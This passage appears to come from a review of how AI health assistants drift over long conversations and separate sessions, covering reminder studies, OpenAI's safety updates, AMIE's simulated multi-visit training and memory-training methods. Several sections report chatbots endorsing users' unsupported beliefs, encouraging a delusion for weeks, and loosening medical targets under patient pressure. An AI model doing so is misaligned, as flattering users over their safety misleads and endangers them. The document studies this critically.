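With $c = 0.2$, $k = 0.2$ and no reminders, $D^*$ is 1.0, so the target levels off at 8%. A reminder worth 0.1 points in every session lowers that to 7.5%. Without reminders, a stronger pull of $k = 0.5$ would hold the target at 7.4%. With no pull ($k = 0$), the target keeps rising as in the table above. Even if the target levels off, that level may be unsafe.

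Dongre and colleagues measured distance differently, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions for the next word:

$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y) \log \frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

The tested model gives word $y$ the probability $q_t(y)$, and the reference model, GPT-4.1, gives it $p_t(y)$. In one task, models had to rewrite a passage in a formal style over eight turns while the user pushed for a more casual one. In another, models played customers of an online shop or an airline. To find the level $D^*$ at which drift settles, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change in drift from one turn to the next, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$, where $D_t$ is the drift at turn $t$. This gives $D^* = -a/b$. The fitted levels below are close to those they plotted for the rewriting task.

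| Model | Slope $b$, no reminders | $R^2$, no reminders | $D^*$, no reminders | $D^*$, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 0.49 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 0.49 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 0.72 | 20.4 | 17.6 |

For Llama 3.1 8B without reminders, $a$ is 29.2. At a distance of 25, the line predicts a change of $29.2 - 1.43 \times 25$, or about −6.6, reducing the distance to 18.4. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force. They also report that reminders consistently lowered the level, but the level for Llama 3.1 70B went up.

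The slopes are weak evidence for a restoring force. Suppose $D_t$ just scatters at random around a fixed mean $\mu$, with no connection between one turn and the next. Then a high value is usually followed by a lower one:

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1} - D_t \mid D_t] = \mu - D_t$$

The slope is −1, and the line explains half of the variance ($R^2$ = 0.5). The fits for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B without reminders match these values almost exactly. The results suggest that divergence didn't keep growing over eight turns, but they don't show that anything would pull advice back once it had moved. Each fit also appears to use only seven data points, since the published rank correlations are all values that seven points can produce. With so few points, even a random walk tends to give a negative slope.

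The customer simulations are better evidence that reminders help. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% in three models. A judge model's ratings of how well the models kept to their goals rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

### From one conversation to several months

These results may not carry over to months of separate sessions. Within one conversation, the original goal is still in the text, so the model can return to it. Across sessions, the memory system may have replaced "7%, set by the doctor" with "7.6%", which removes the pull back to 7% and leaves $k$ near zero. The patient and the model can also change between sessions. Divergence between word probabilities is also a poor measure of danger, because changing 7% to 8% alters only one number in an answer, while a friendlier tone alters many words.

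Even within one conversation, drift does not always level off early. Leins and colleagues had four models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Without intervention, the average score for ADHD symptoms fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a 54-point scale and was still falling at the end. Leins and colleagues suggest that the customers in Dongre and colleagues' simulations may have stayed on course because the other party kept bringing up the task. In the ADHD conversations, nobody restated the student's persona, just as a patient complaining about a diet doesn't restate the target.

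Leins and colleagues also compared several kinds of reminder. A generic two-sentence reminder slowed the decline by 22% to 27%, and repeating the full description of the student slowed it by 35% to 38%. The best method slowed it by 87%, using a second model to compare the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and then write a short instruction about what had slipped. Timing reminders by measured drift had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule.

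For the diabetes patient, a generic reminder might be to follow the doctor's plan. A specific reminder would be that the target has moved from 7% to 7.6% since March and that the record contains no new clinical fact to explain the change. Nobody has tested specific reminders on medical advice, and they work only if the system still has the original target.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested reminders against a different problem, in which assistants come to endorse a user's unsupported beliefs. Their small study, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, was presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. Nine simulated users each had three 12-turn conversations. The assistant received periodic grounding prompts in one conversation, a single safety instruction in another, and neither in the third. Two judge models scored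 how far the assistant confirmed the beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73), but by only 0.03 points compared with the single instruction (interval 0.20 lower to 0.18 higher). Repeating the prompts probably helps little, if at all, over 12 turns. It might matter more over months, since a single instruction has much longer to lose its effect or drop out of the record. Liu and colleagues removed the prompts before scoring, but a program still correctly guessed the condition from the assistant's wording 56% of the time, against 33% by chance, so the style may have affected the judges' scores.

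### Resisting drift without becoming rigid

An assistant that never changed its advice would avoid drift, but it would be dangerous for the patient who fainted. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) is a benchmark meant to test for both errors. It has 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, in which users' opinions on health, politics, values and products sometimes change because of new evidence and sometimes come under pressure without any. After a session, a model estimates what the user now believes.

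One of their measures, the Evidence Sensitivity Index, translates well to medical advice:

$$\text{ESI} = P(\text{update} \mid \text{new evidence}) - P(\text{update} \mid \text{no new evidence})$$

An assistant that changes the HbA1c target after 90% of relevant new facts and 50% of mere complaints would score 0.4. One that always changes the target would score 0, as would one that never does.

Myakala and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off between following genuine changes of mind and resisting drift. With access to past sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for following evidence-based changes and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. Across the seven models, access to past sessions raised the score for following changes by an average of 0.09 and hardly changed the score for resisting drift.

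The evidence for a general trade-off is weak, though. Across all seven models, the two scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.5. The contrast comes mostly from GPT-4o.

The drift score is also flawed. It is one minus the similarity between the direction in which the model's estimate moved and the direction in which the user's belief moved. If the user's belief stayed the same, the similarity is zero, so the model gets a perfect score however far its estimate moved. If the belief shifted slightly, a model that correctly followed it loses points. Some of the apparent trade-off may therefore come from the formula.

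The evidence index doesn't have this problem. All seven models scored above zero on it, from 0.19 for Llama 3 8B to 0.63 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they were at least somewhat more likely to revise their estimates when there was evidence. However, the models date from 2024 and were only estimating what users believed. The histories were fixed in advance, so no model could persuade a user, and none gave advice. The study didn't test whether an assistant can hold a target through five complaints and still change it after one dangerous low.

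### Harm without a single unsafe message

Suppose the diabetes patient asks each week whether it is all right to skip a blood-sugar reading, and the assistant says that missing one is no disaster. Each answer is defensible, so a reviewer who looks at one message at a time will find nothing wrong, but after ten weeks the patient has no readings.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, written mostly by psychiatrists and other clinicians (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues), describes a minority of users who move towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks of conversation with a chatbot. A user can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and a growing preoccupation with the chatbot, even if the chatbot never writes anything overtly unsafe. Most safety tests miss this because they score a single reply or the end of a short script.

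Their paper is a viewpoint based largely on clinical accounts and publicly reported cases, so it can't show how common such harm is or how often a chatbot causes it. They also point out that a transcript doesn't reliably reveal a person's state of mind, since two people can write similar things while one is calm and the other is in danger. Similarly, the patient who skips readings may send cheerful messages while their blood sugar climbs.

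Escalation is visible in the transcripts of some long conversations. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed over a million words of one man's conversations with ChatGPT. For nearly a month, the chatbot encouraged his belief that the fate of the world was in his hands.

The best picture of repeated use for ordinary illness comes from *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026). They asked 25 patients in China to keep four-week diaries of their language model use and doctor visits. Of 587 diary entries about a consultation, 478 (81%) involved only a language model, 80 both a model and a clinician, and 29 only a clinician. One patient asked a model every day about her recovery from surgery, including what to eat and how to exercise.

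The advice changed what patients did, sometimes for the better. When two chatbots warned a woman that her inflamed ear could be serious, she went to hospital for an examination. But the four-in-five figure means that on most days no clinician was there to notice if the advice had started to get worse, and Cao and colleagues did not measure whether it did. Many long-term users may also see a doctor less often than these participants, who were 25 on average and had joined expecting several medical visits that month.

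Many participants consulted more than one chatbot, so no assistant had the full history. But a second chatbot that has no record of the earlier concessions can serve as a rough version of the fresh reference, if the patient gives it the facts.

### What OpenAI has changed since August 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that broke its rules. OpenAI was also looking for ways to keep ChatGPT's responses safe across separate conversations.

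A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced plans to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. Morrin and colleagues describe a chart from that time showing results from a 40-turn test about self-harm and suicide. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable answers as messages accumulated, while the October version stayed more stable.

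The main change for separate sessions came in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and separates them from ordinary memory. In tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, though OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. Notes that record only facts are also less likely than stored advice to lead a model to treat an old answer as a precedent.

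Progress has not been steady. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update, the company now tests models in long conversations with simulated users who react to what the model writes. On self-harm, the share of messages that followed the rules rose from 85.2% after one update in May to 96.7% after another in June. It then fell to 90.1% when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced that model, so the share that broke the rules tripled. These tests are deliberately hard. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the new model with real users, and it had not yet explained the difference.

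The safety summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a blood-sugar target that loosens by 0.2 points a month would not trigger one.

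## Training on simulated care over several visits

Hospitals have many records of patients whom doctors followed for months, but these records make poor training material for a conversational assistant. A model could still learn from them to keep a blood-sugar target steady, or to connect ibuprofen with a tablet mentioned eight sessions earlier.

### What real records lack

Privacy rules limit who can use patient records. In *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a test of health assistants from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified US hospital records. They had to complete training and accept a data use agreement before using the database, and they do not release the patient histories they extracted.

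Records are also sparse. They list diagnoses, prescriptions and lab results, but contain little about the weeks between visits and rarely include what doctor and patient said to each other. Even transcripts can lack the patient's history. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues at Google, 2025) started with a collection of real and simulated medical dialogues in which the follow-up visits had no account of earlier ones. The researchers had a model read each conversation and list what the doctor must already have known.

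A deeper problem is that a record shows only what happened after the treatment the patient received. Suppose that 1,000 patients take metformin and 100 of them have failing kidneys. Doctors stop the drug for 80 of those 100, and for 10 of the other 900. Stopping lowers the chance of a serious complication from 30% to 20% for patients with failing kidneys, and everyone else has a 2% chance either way. The records will show complications in 18% of the patients who stopped and 2.6% of those who carried on. A model trained on these totals would wrongly predict that stopping metformin raises the risk. Statisticians can correct for kidney function if the record includes it, but not for a reason that the doctor never wrote down.

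Simulation could in principle avoid these problems. A fictional patient has no privacy to lose, the conversation is complete, and a developer can try two treatments on the same patient and compare the results.

### Writing a patient's next three visits

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for medical conversations. Its first version, introduced in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), learned partly from simulated consultations with automatic feedback. For disease management, Palepu and colleagues needed simulated patients who returned for later visits.

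They began with vignettes, short descriptions of fictional patients based on medical information from web searches. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, then wrote an outline for each of up to three visits. Each outline gives the test results that have arrived since the last visit, what the doctor and patient each want, which diagnoses are now likely or ruled out, and what the doctor orders next.

In an example from the supplement to the journal version, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), parents seek help for a child, Javier, who has weak, floppy muscles. The outline for the second visit includes a normal heart tracing and raised levels of two muscle enzymes. The doctor rules out a congenital heart defect, considers a neuromuscular disorder likely, orders a muscle biopsy and schedules the next visit for two weeks later.

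Gemini 1.5 Pro then turned each outline into a conversation of 20 to 40 messages. Many simulations use one model for the patient and another for the doctor, so that the doctor has to find out what is wrong. Here Gemini wrote both parts in a single call, which is cheaper, but it already had the diagnosis when it wrote the doctor's lines.

The next step, automatic criticism, partly guards against this. The model reviewed each draft for communication, teaching, management and reasoning, and judged whether a doctor could have reached the diagnosis from what the patient said. It then rewrote the dialogue to fix any faults. In Javier's case, it criticised the doctor for not explaining enough about the possible disorders and their treatment. A separate filter discarded dialogues in which the doctor invented or misremembered facts, gave unsafe advice or repeated questions. Because Gemini 1.5 Pro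 also ran this filter, a medical error the model misses could pass every check.

### From dialogues to a trained doctor model

Palepu and colleagues joined each patient's visits into one transcript, with the test results inserted between them. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to predict the doctor's next message $m$ from everything before it, $h$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(m \mid h)$$

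where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Since $h$ includes the earlier visits, a message in visit 3 that relies on a fact from visit 1 gives the model practice in using that fact. The training mix also included single-visit dialogues, medical questions and summaries of health records.

Reinforcement learning came next. It used a reward model, which learns to score responses from pairs in which a human or another model preferred one to the other. Developers usually fit the scores $r$ so that they predict these preferences:

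$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If response A scores one point higher than response B, A should win about 73% of comparisons between them. These scores then served as the reward for AMIE's own responses.

This stage contained no multi-visit dialogues. The 4,483 preference pairs came from single-visit dialogues, heart cases, breast cancer cases, exam questions and record summaries. AMIE then practised on 13,104 single-visit dialogues and 191 exam questions. Humans compared replies within a conversation in only 470 of the pairs. For the 1,573 heart and breast cancer pairs, the human expert's recommendation counted as the better one by default. AMIE was therefore not rewarded for remembering earlier visits, and it learned about follow-up mostly by imitating text that Gemini 1.5 Pro had written or rewritten.

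### A fast agent that talks and a slow one that plans

AMIE divides its work between two agents. The dialogue agent replies to the patient within a few seconds. It calls its model three times, first to plan what to ask or say, then to draft the reply, and finally to revise it, for example by removing a question the patient has already answered.

The management agent takes about 80 seconds to plan the patient's care. It writes up to five search queries to select guidelines from a collection of 627, which is too long for the model to read at once. Meanwhile, it drafts four plans in parallel. It then reads about six complete guidelines, or 256,000 tokens, and merges the drafts into one plan. The software lets the agent cite only guidelines it has retrieved, so it cannot invent a source, but it can still cite one that doesn't support the recommendation.

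Both agents share a state that persists between visits. Its main parts are a patient summary, a differential diagnosis (the most probable condition and the plausible alternatives) and the current management plan. The summary has a separate field for drug history, and the model has instructions to note how the patient's condition has changed over several visits when it updates the state. In the knee-pain example, the drug history should therefore still list lisinopril and the diuretic in session 9. The management agent also has instructions to check the drug history for interactions whenever it considers a drug.

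AMIE's dialogue agent reads the transcripts of past visits as well as the summary. That works well for three visits, but AMIE could hardly reread a year of sessions before every reply. It would then have to rely mostly on the summary, and Palepu and colleagues did not test how well the summary preserves the history after a hundred updates.

The dialogue agent may also work from a plan that is a few messages old, as the team acknowledges in the peer review file for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026). If a patient mentions a new drug, the plan may not reflect it yet, though the dialogue agent can still see the patient's message. The management agent writes a final plan after the conversation ends.

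### AMIE against 21 physicians

Palepu and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India on 100 fictional cases, each with three visits. Half the cases had an added difficulty, such as a patient who gave inconsistent information or had several illnesses. For each case, the same actor played the patient twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order. Neither the actors nor the specialists who rated the conversations and plans knew which was which.

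The specialists rated AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 88% of first visits, against 74% for the physicians. At the second and third visits, the difference was no longer significant. AMIE's lead in precision lasted longer. A precise plan gives, for instance, a drug's name, dose and frequency instead of only its class. The table gives AMIE's rate first, then the physicians'.

| Specialists' rating | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
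|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments precise enough | 94% vs 67% | 90% vs 70% | 91% vs 70% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 89% vs 75% | 91% vs 76% | 93% vs 81% |
| Tests precise enough | 91% vs 91% | 99% vs 84% | 100% vs 88% |

Physicians avoided inappropriate tests slightly more often at the second visit (83% against 79%) and the third (86% against 83%), but these differences could easily be due to chance.

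Precision probably matters less in a real clinic, where ordering software often fills in standard doses. The guideline ratings also favoured AMIE somewhat, because the physicians weren't British but the guidelines were, and because AMIE could read six guidelines in about a minute. The p-value reported for appropriate follow-up recommendations at the first visit looks like a mistake. AMIE scored 100% and the physicians 98%, with a reported p-value below 0.001, but a difference of two cases in 100 is well within chance (p = 0.5 on an exact test). A referee for *Nature* asked about this result.

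Specialists and actors in the study also answered a direct question about memory. They could say that the doctor had forgotten something important from earlier visits, had forgotten only unimportant things, or had remembered everything important. Palepu and colleagues show the answers only in appendix charts and do not discuss them in their results. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that specialists mostly agreed on whether AMIE had remembered at least as well as the physician. Their agreement score of 0.88 means two specialists gave the same verdict about 94% of the time.

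AMIE had to remember at most two earlier chats and had the full text of both, so even a perfect memory score would be weak evidence of how it would perform over a year of care. The visits took place about two days apart, even when the scenario set them weeks or months apart. Palepu and colleagues think this helped the physicians, who had less time to forget. Google's announcement of the journal version, *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* (Schaekermann, 2026), describes AMIE as evolving towards long-term disease management. The cases did represent long-term management, but the test consisted of three text chats with an actor, usually within about a week.

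### Special training or a better base model?

*Nature* published the study on 17 June 2026, according to Nature Asia (2026). The version of AMIE that the study compared with physicians ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was several generations old by the time of publication.

After a referee asked where AMIE's abilities came from, the team reran the study entirely in simulation. A model played the patients in all 100 cases over three visits, and another call to the same model scored the results. According to the referee, Gemini 2.5 Flash without AMIE's special training did substantially better than the trained AMIE. On many ratings, the management agent and the three-step replies added very little.

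The rerun has its own weakness, because Gemini 2.5 Flash also played the patients and judged the answers, and models tend to favour text like their own. However, a test with fixed answers suggests the same conclusion. The test, RxQA, is a set of multiple-choice questions that the team based on US and UK drug information. When they could consult drug labels, GPT-5 and a version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 76.3% on the US questions. The referee noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone did about as well as that version of AMIE.

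So training on simulated visits improved the older model less than general progress improved the newer one. The training could still help Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the rerun didn't include a version trained on the same dialogues. Testing one would be the natural next experiment.

Another referee doubted that the physicians were a fair baseline. The team initially shared two cases in full. In one, about rheumatoid arthritis, the physician jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions. The team later agreed to release all 120 cases, including 20 it had used for development, so outsiders will be able to check how typical this was.

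### One conversation with real patients

AMIE has also talked to real patients, but only once each. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred of them completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat live and never had to stop one for safety reasons.

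AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Blinded raters found no significant difference between AMIE's plans and the clinicians' in appropriateness or safety, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment, so their plans were not fully independent of AMIE.

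Brodeur and colleagues checked each patient's record eight weeks later to find the final diagnosis, but AMIE had only one conversation with each patient, so the study did not test follow-up. They also limited the study to appointments about a single complaint, which leaves out much of what makes chronic disease difficult. These patients used a different version of AMIE, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no medical fine-tuning. The team used simulated patients and clinician feedback only to improve AMIE's prompts. No published trial has had real patients return to a model trained on simulated follow-up visits.

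### A health agent that selects its own lessons

HealthJev, a health agent from Li and colleagues, instead keeps its main model fixed and improves by adding to its memory. Two memory layers hold safety rules and medical knowledge, and conversations with users cannot change them. Three more hold the user's profile, reusable procedures (such as how to plan dinners for someone who often eats late) and dated notes on single episodes. A patient's complaints therefore can't loosen the safety rules, but a personal HbA1c target would belong in the profile, where it could still drift.

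After each completed case, HealthJev writes a candidate lesson. A bad lesson could spoil many later answers, so a small model called JevGate decides which ones to keep. It reads the lesson together with the case and estimates the probability $p$ that the lesson is worth keeping. The lesson enters memory if

$$p \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold set separately for each type of task. A decision takes a median of 86 milliseconds, far less than a large model would need.

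JevGate learned from 11,290 labelled examples. On 600 new examples, half of them lessons worth keeping, its agreement with the reference labels rose from 53%, barely better than guessing, to 74%. In use, it was a fairly loose filter, admitting 82% of all lessons.

JevGate also has the correct answer when it evaluates a lesson, which a health assistant would not. Its training examples came from six tasks with known answers, including medical calculations, eye images and predictions of hospital readmission. When a patient asks about a sore knee, nobody may know for weeks whether the advice was right. JevGate also evaluates general lessons, whereas deciding which facts about a patient to store or update is a separate skill that a model can learn through reinforcement learning.

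With its lessons, HealthJev beat the plain model by an average of 13.3 percentage points across the six tasks. But HealthJev could also use a calculator, databases and literature searches, while the plain model had no tools. Lessons from genetics questions raised HealthJev's score on diabetes readmission by 29.5 points, nearly as much as lessons about readmission did (31.0 points). Genetics lessons seem unlikely to help much with readmission, so the tools, which on this task included a table of readmission rates, may explain most of the gain.

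### Ninety days with 20 simulated users

For a longer test, Li and colleagues simulated 90 days of daily conversations with each of 20 users. Every user had the diagnoses, drugs and lab results of a real MIMIC-IV patient, plus an invented job, household and personality (anxious, terse or avoidant, for example). A language model played the user and could mention no clinical facts beyond those in the script. A typical check was whether the assistant gave the new dose on day 45 after a dose change on day 12.

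HealthJev averaged 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three other memory systems, MemoryBank, Mem0 and Memp, scored 0.634, 0.593 and 0.502, and an agent with no memory scored 0.510. Every memory system except Memp therefore beat the agent with no memory, and did so by a wider margin than HealthJev's lead over MemoryBank.

That gap is less certain than Li and colleagues' p-values suggest. They report about 0.0001 or lower for each comparison, but they treat all 1,800 days as independent observations, and days with the same user are not independent. HealthJev did better than MemoryBank for 15 of the 20 users, which gives a p-value of about 0.04 on a simple sign test.

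The scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of safety. One judge model, GLM-5.2, gave each day a single score that covered recall, outdated values, numerical accuracy, dangerous readings, privacy and general helpfulness, and no human checked it. A lead of 0.034 could come from fewer dangerous answers or from better handling of private details. Only 1.8% of the users' goals, about 84 of 4,680, were questions about medication. The recall checks went back at most 25 days, so they would not test whether an assistant answering a question about ibuprofen in March still took account of the lisinopril from January.

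### What simulated patients leave out

The most serious omission is that the advice has no effect on the patient's health. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the outlines for all of a patient's visits before it wrote the first conversation. The actors' scripts fixed the test results and responses to treatment in advance, and HealthJev's users reported values from an existing hospital record. In each case, the patient's next condition $x_{t+1}$ does not depend on the assistant's action $a_t$:

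$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t) = P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t)$$

An assistant that recommends ibuprofen in session 9 would see the same kidney result in session 12 as one that warned against it. These simulations therefore can't compare two treatments in the same patient, which would have been their main advantage over real records. A judge can still reward advice that looks right, but the model can't learn from how the advice affects the patient.

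Simulated patients are also unusually reliable. HealthJev's users turn up every day for 90 days, and AMIE's return for each visit with new results to discuss. Real patients skip blood tests, stop taking tablets without mentioning it, and go a month without contact. A patient who goes silent after reporting dizziness may need help more than one who writes every day, but a model trained only on complete sets of visits has no examples of patients going silent.

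The conversations are also more focused than real ones. Palepu and colleagues acknowledge that their cases kept largely to the patient's main complaint between visits. In a short script about one illness, most details are included because they matter to the diagnosis. A model trained on such scripts could learn to treat everything a patient mentions as relevant, which would be a problem in a long record full of old doses and other people's illnesses.

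Developers can test for the first of these problems before training. They could run the same simulated patient twice, changing only the advice about ibuprofen, and see whether the kidney results ever differ. If they don't, a programmer could add a rule that makes kidney injury more likely when a patient takes all three drugs. But the programmer would have to choose how much more likely, and published estimates of the added risk from this combination differ about thirtyfold.

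## Training a model to manage its own memory

To teach a model to keep good notes, a developer needs only a history in which a fact changes and a question with a known answer. Simulating kidney injury is harder in this respect, because the programmer has to guess the size of a medical risk.

### Why not wait for a better model?

Most of the memory systems described so far follow fixed instructions for writing notes, and a stronger model might follow them better. Patel (2026) tested this in *Supersede* with 78 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, such as where a friend lives. Each model answered once with the relevant sessions in full view and again from its notes alone. To produce the notes, it read one session at a time and rewrote them, using at most 300 characters.

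| Model | Full sessions | Notes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

With only notes, GPT-5.4 missed 13 questions it had answered correctly from the full text, and correctly answered one it had missed. When asked where Rachel had moved, it replied that it had no information about her. GPT-5.4 is now several versions old, and the gap may be smaller for newer models.

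A limit of 300 characters also allows only about 50 words, too few for many patients' drug lists. To see whether the limit explained the failures, Patel took 25 of the questions and lengthened the history from about 2 sessions to about 48. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28%, and raising the limit to about 7,150 characters left it at 28%. With the larger memory, the model corrected four answers but got four others wrong that it had previously got right. Twenty-five questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit from more space. The extra sessions were unrelated chat, so the test shows how distraction damages notes, but not what happens when a dose changes ten times.

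Patel then built a training environment with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{cur}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{stale}}$$

Here $r_{\text{cur}}$ is 1 if the final answer gives the current value and 0 if not, $r_{\text{stale}}$ is −1 if the answer asserts a superseded value, and $\lambda$ is the weight of that penalty. The reported runs used only $r_{\text{cur}}$. The marking program checks whether the current value appears anywhere in the answer, so a reply that gives both the old and new lisinopril doses would score 1 without the penalty and 0 with it at $\lambda = 1$.

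The training applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, using 2,000 generated histories of six to eight sessions. In one history, a user moves from Chicago to Atlanta and also chats about desks and recipes. The average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97. The run then stopped automatically because nearly every attempt was succeeding and the advantages had fallen to zero. On the 78 LongMemEval questions, the model's correct answers rose from 7 to 13.

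This is thin evidence. It comes from a single training run, and Patel works at Vrin, a memory company. The p-value is about 0.03 if the trained model kept all seven of its original correct answers and added six, but 0.07 if it lost one and gained seven. A model that still gets 65 of 78 questions wrong is also no use to a patient. But the model trained on simple, artificial histories, so the result hints that the skill can carry over to less tidy conversations. Later methods with larger gains make the case for training more convincing.

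Training can also entrench outdated information. *Route to Remember* (2026) studies memory held in a model's weights instead of in notes. Developers can try to stop a model from forgetting by having it practise its old answers. The paper reports that this reduced some forgetting but badly damaged performance on facts that had changed, because the practice retaught the model the old values.

### Which note deserves the reward?

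Suppose the patient mentions lisinopril in session 1 but doesn't ask about ibuprofen until session 40. The model isn't rewarded for storing the lisinopril note until then, after it has made hundreds of other decisions about what to store. This is the credit assignment problem, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) identifies the delay as the main obstacle to learned memory policies.

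Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, estimate how much harder a long history makes it. Suppose the final score is the sum of contributions $c_i$ from $K$ memory operations, which are uncorrelated and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. The signal from one operation has to stand out against the noise from all of them:

$$\text{SNR}_i = \frac{|\mathbb{E}[c_i]|}{\sigma\sqrt{K}}$$

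The number of attempts needed to detect that signal therefore grows in proportion to $K$. With ten decisions per session, 40 sessions would take about 400 times as many attempts as a single decision. Real contributions are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

Memory-R1, a 2025 method that trained a model to add, update and delete notes, gave one reward at the end of the whole history. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, still share one result across all sessions, but they average it over many questions. Their model makes 16 attempts at building a memory from the same history, before it sees any question. It then answers the same $M$ questions from each memory. Session $k$ of attempt $i$ receives

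$$R_{\text{mem}}^{i,k} = \lambda\, r_{\text{tool}}^{i,k} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_{\text{outcome}}^{i,j}$$

The first term rewards the model for issuing valid commands to its memory. The second is the average score on the questions, which is the same for every session. If the assistant gives the right answer about ibuprofen, the session in which the patient mentioned lisinopril gets no more reward for it than a session about hiking.

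Even this crude signal helps. Zhang and colleagues created a test called Ledger-QA, in which a user mentions purchases over as many as 500 sessions and then asks for totals. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 53% after training on this task, compared with 30% for the same system without reinforcement learning. At 500 sessions it scored 25%, while the best competing method scored 12%. Training did not make the model better at adding up lists of numbers, so the improvement probably came from keeping better records.

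### Questions after every session

Asking questions sooner shortens the delay. For Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemBuilder*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote five questions about each of roughly 2,400 sessions, based on the session itself and up to 20 related memories from earlier ones. During training, the model made eight attempts at updating the memory after each session, and a second model tried to answer the five questions from each version. The reward for an attempt is

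$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{valid}] \cdot \frac{\text{correct answers}}{5} \cdot (1 - \lambda \ell)$$

The first factor is 0 if the update is malformed and 1 otherwise. The penalty $\ell$, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the notes' length falls outside an accepted range, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. Four correct answers with $\ell = 0.25$ would earn 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

Shen and colleagues tested the result on LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations between fictional people. With memories written by an untrained 4-billion-weight model, 68.1% of answers were correct. Accuracy rose to 81.7% after the model learned to imitate the updates of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, and to 84.2% after reinforcement learning. With Sonnet's own memories, it was 82.6%. Most of the gain in average accuracy therefore came from imitation.

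The frequency of the questions did matter, though. When only one session in eight had a reward, reinforcement learning lowered accuracy to 80.9%, slightly below what imitation alone had achieved.

Frequent questions reward the model more reliably for writing a note than for keeping it. Suppose the model records lisinopril in session 1 and deletes it while tidying its notes in session 20. It loses reward only if one of the five questions for session 20 depends on lisinopril, and none will if that session was about a holiday.

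MemBuilder limits the danger by adding new entries that refer to old ones, instead of overwriting them. Its core memory, the block that the model always sees, is an exception. Before training, the model mostly added text to this block, but afterwards 87% of its edits replaced text. Replacing text keeps a profile current, but it can erase the record of an allergy. The model also has to shorten the block when it grows too long. Shen and colleagues list identity, relationships, personality, preferences and long-term goals among the essentials to preserve, but they don't list health.

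### Attempts that no longer share a memory

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but after a few sessions the attempts no longer face the same task. Suppose the first attempt stores lisinopril in session 1 and the second does not. In session 4, both write the same note about the diuretic. The first attempt later gets the ibuprofen question right and the second gets it wrong. If each attempt gets one reward for its whole history, GRPO then encourages that note in the first attempt and discourages it in the second.

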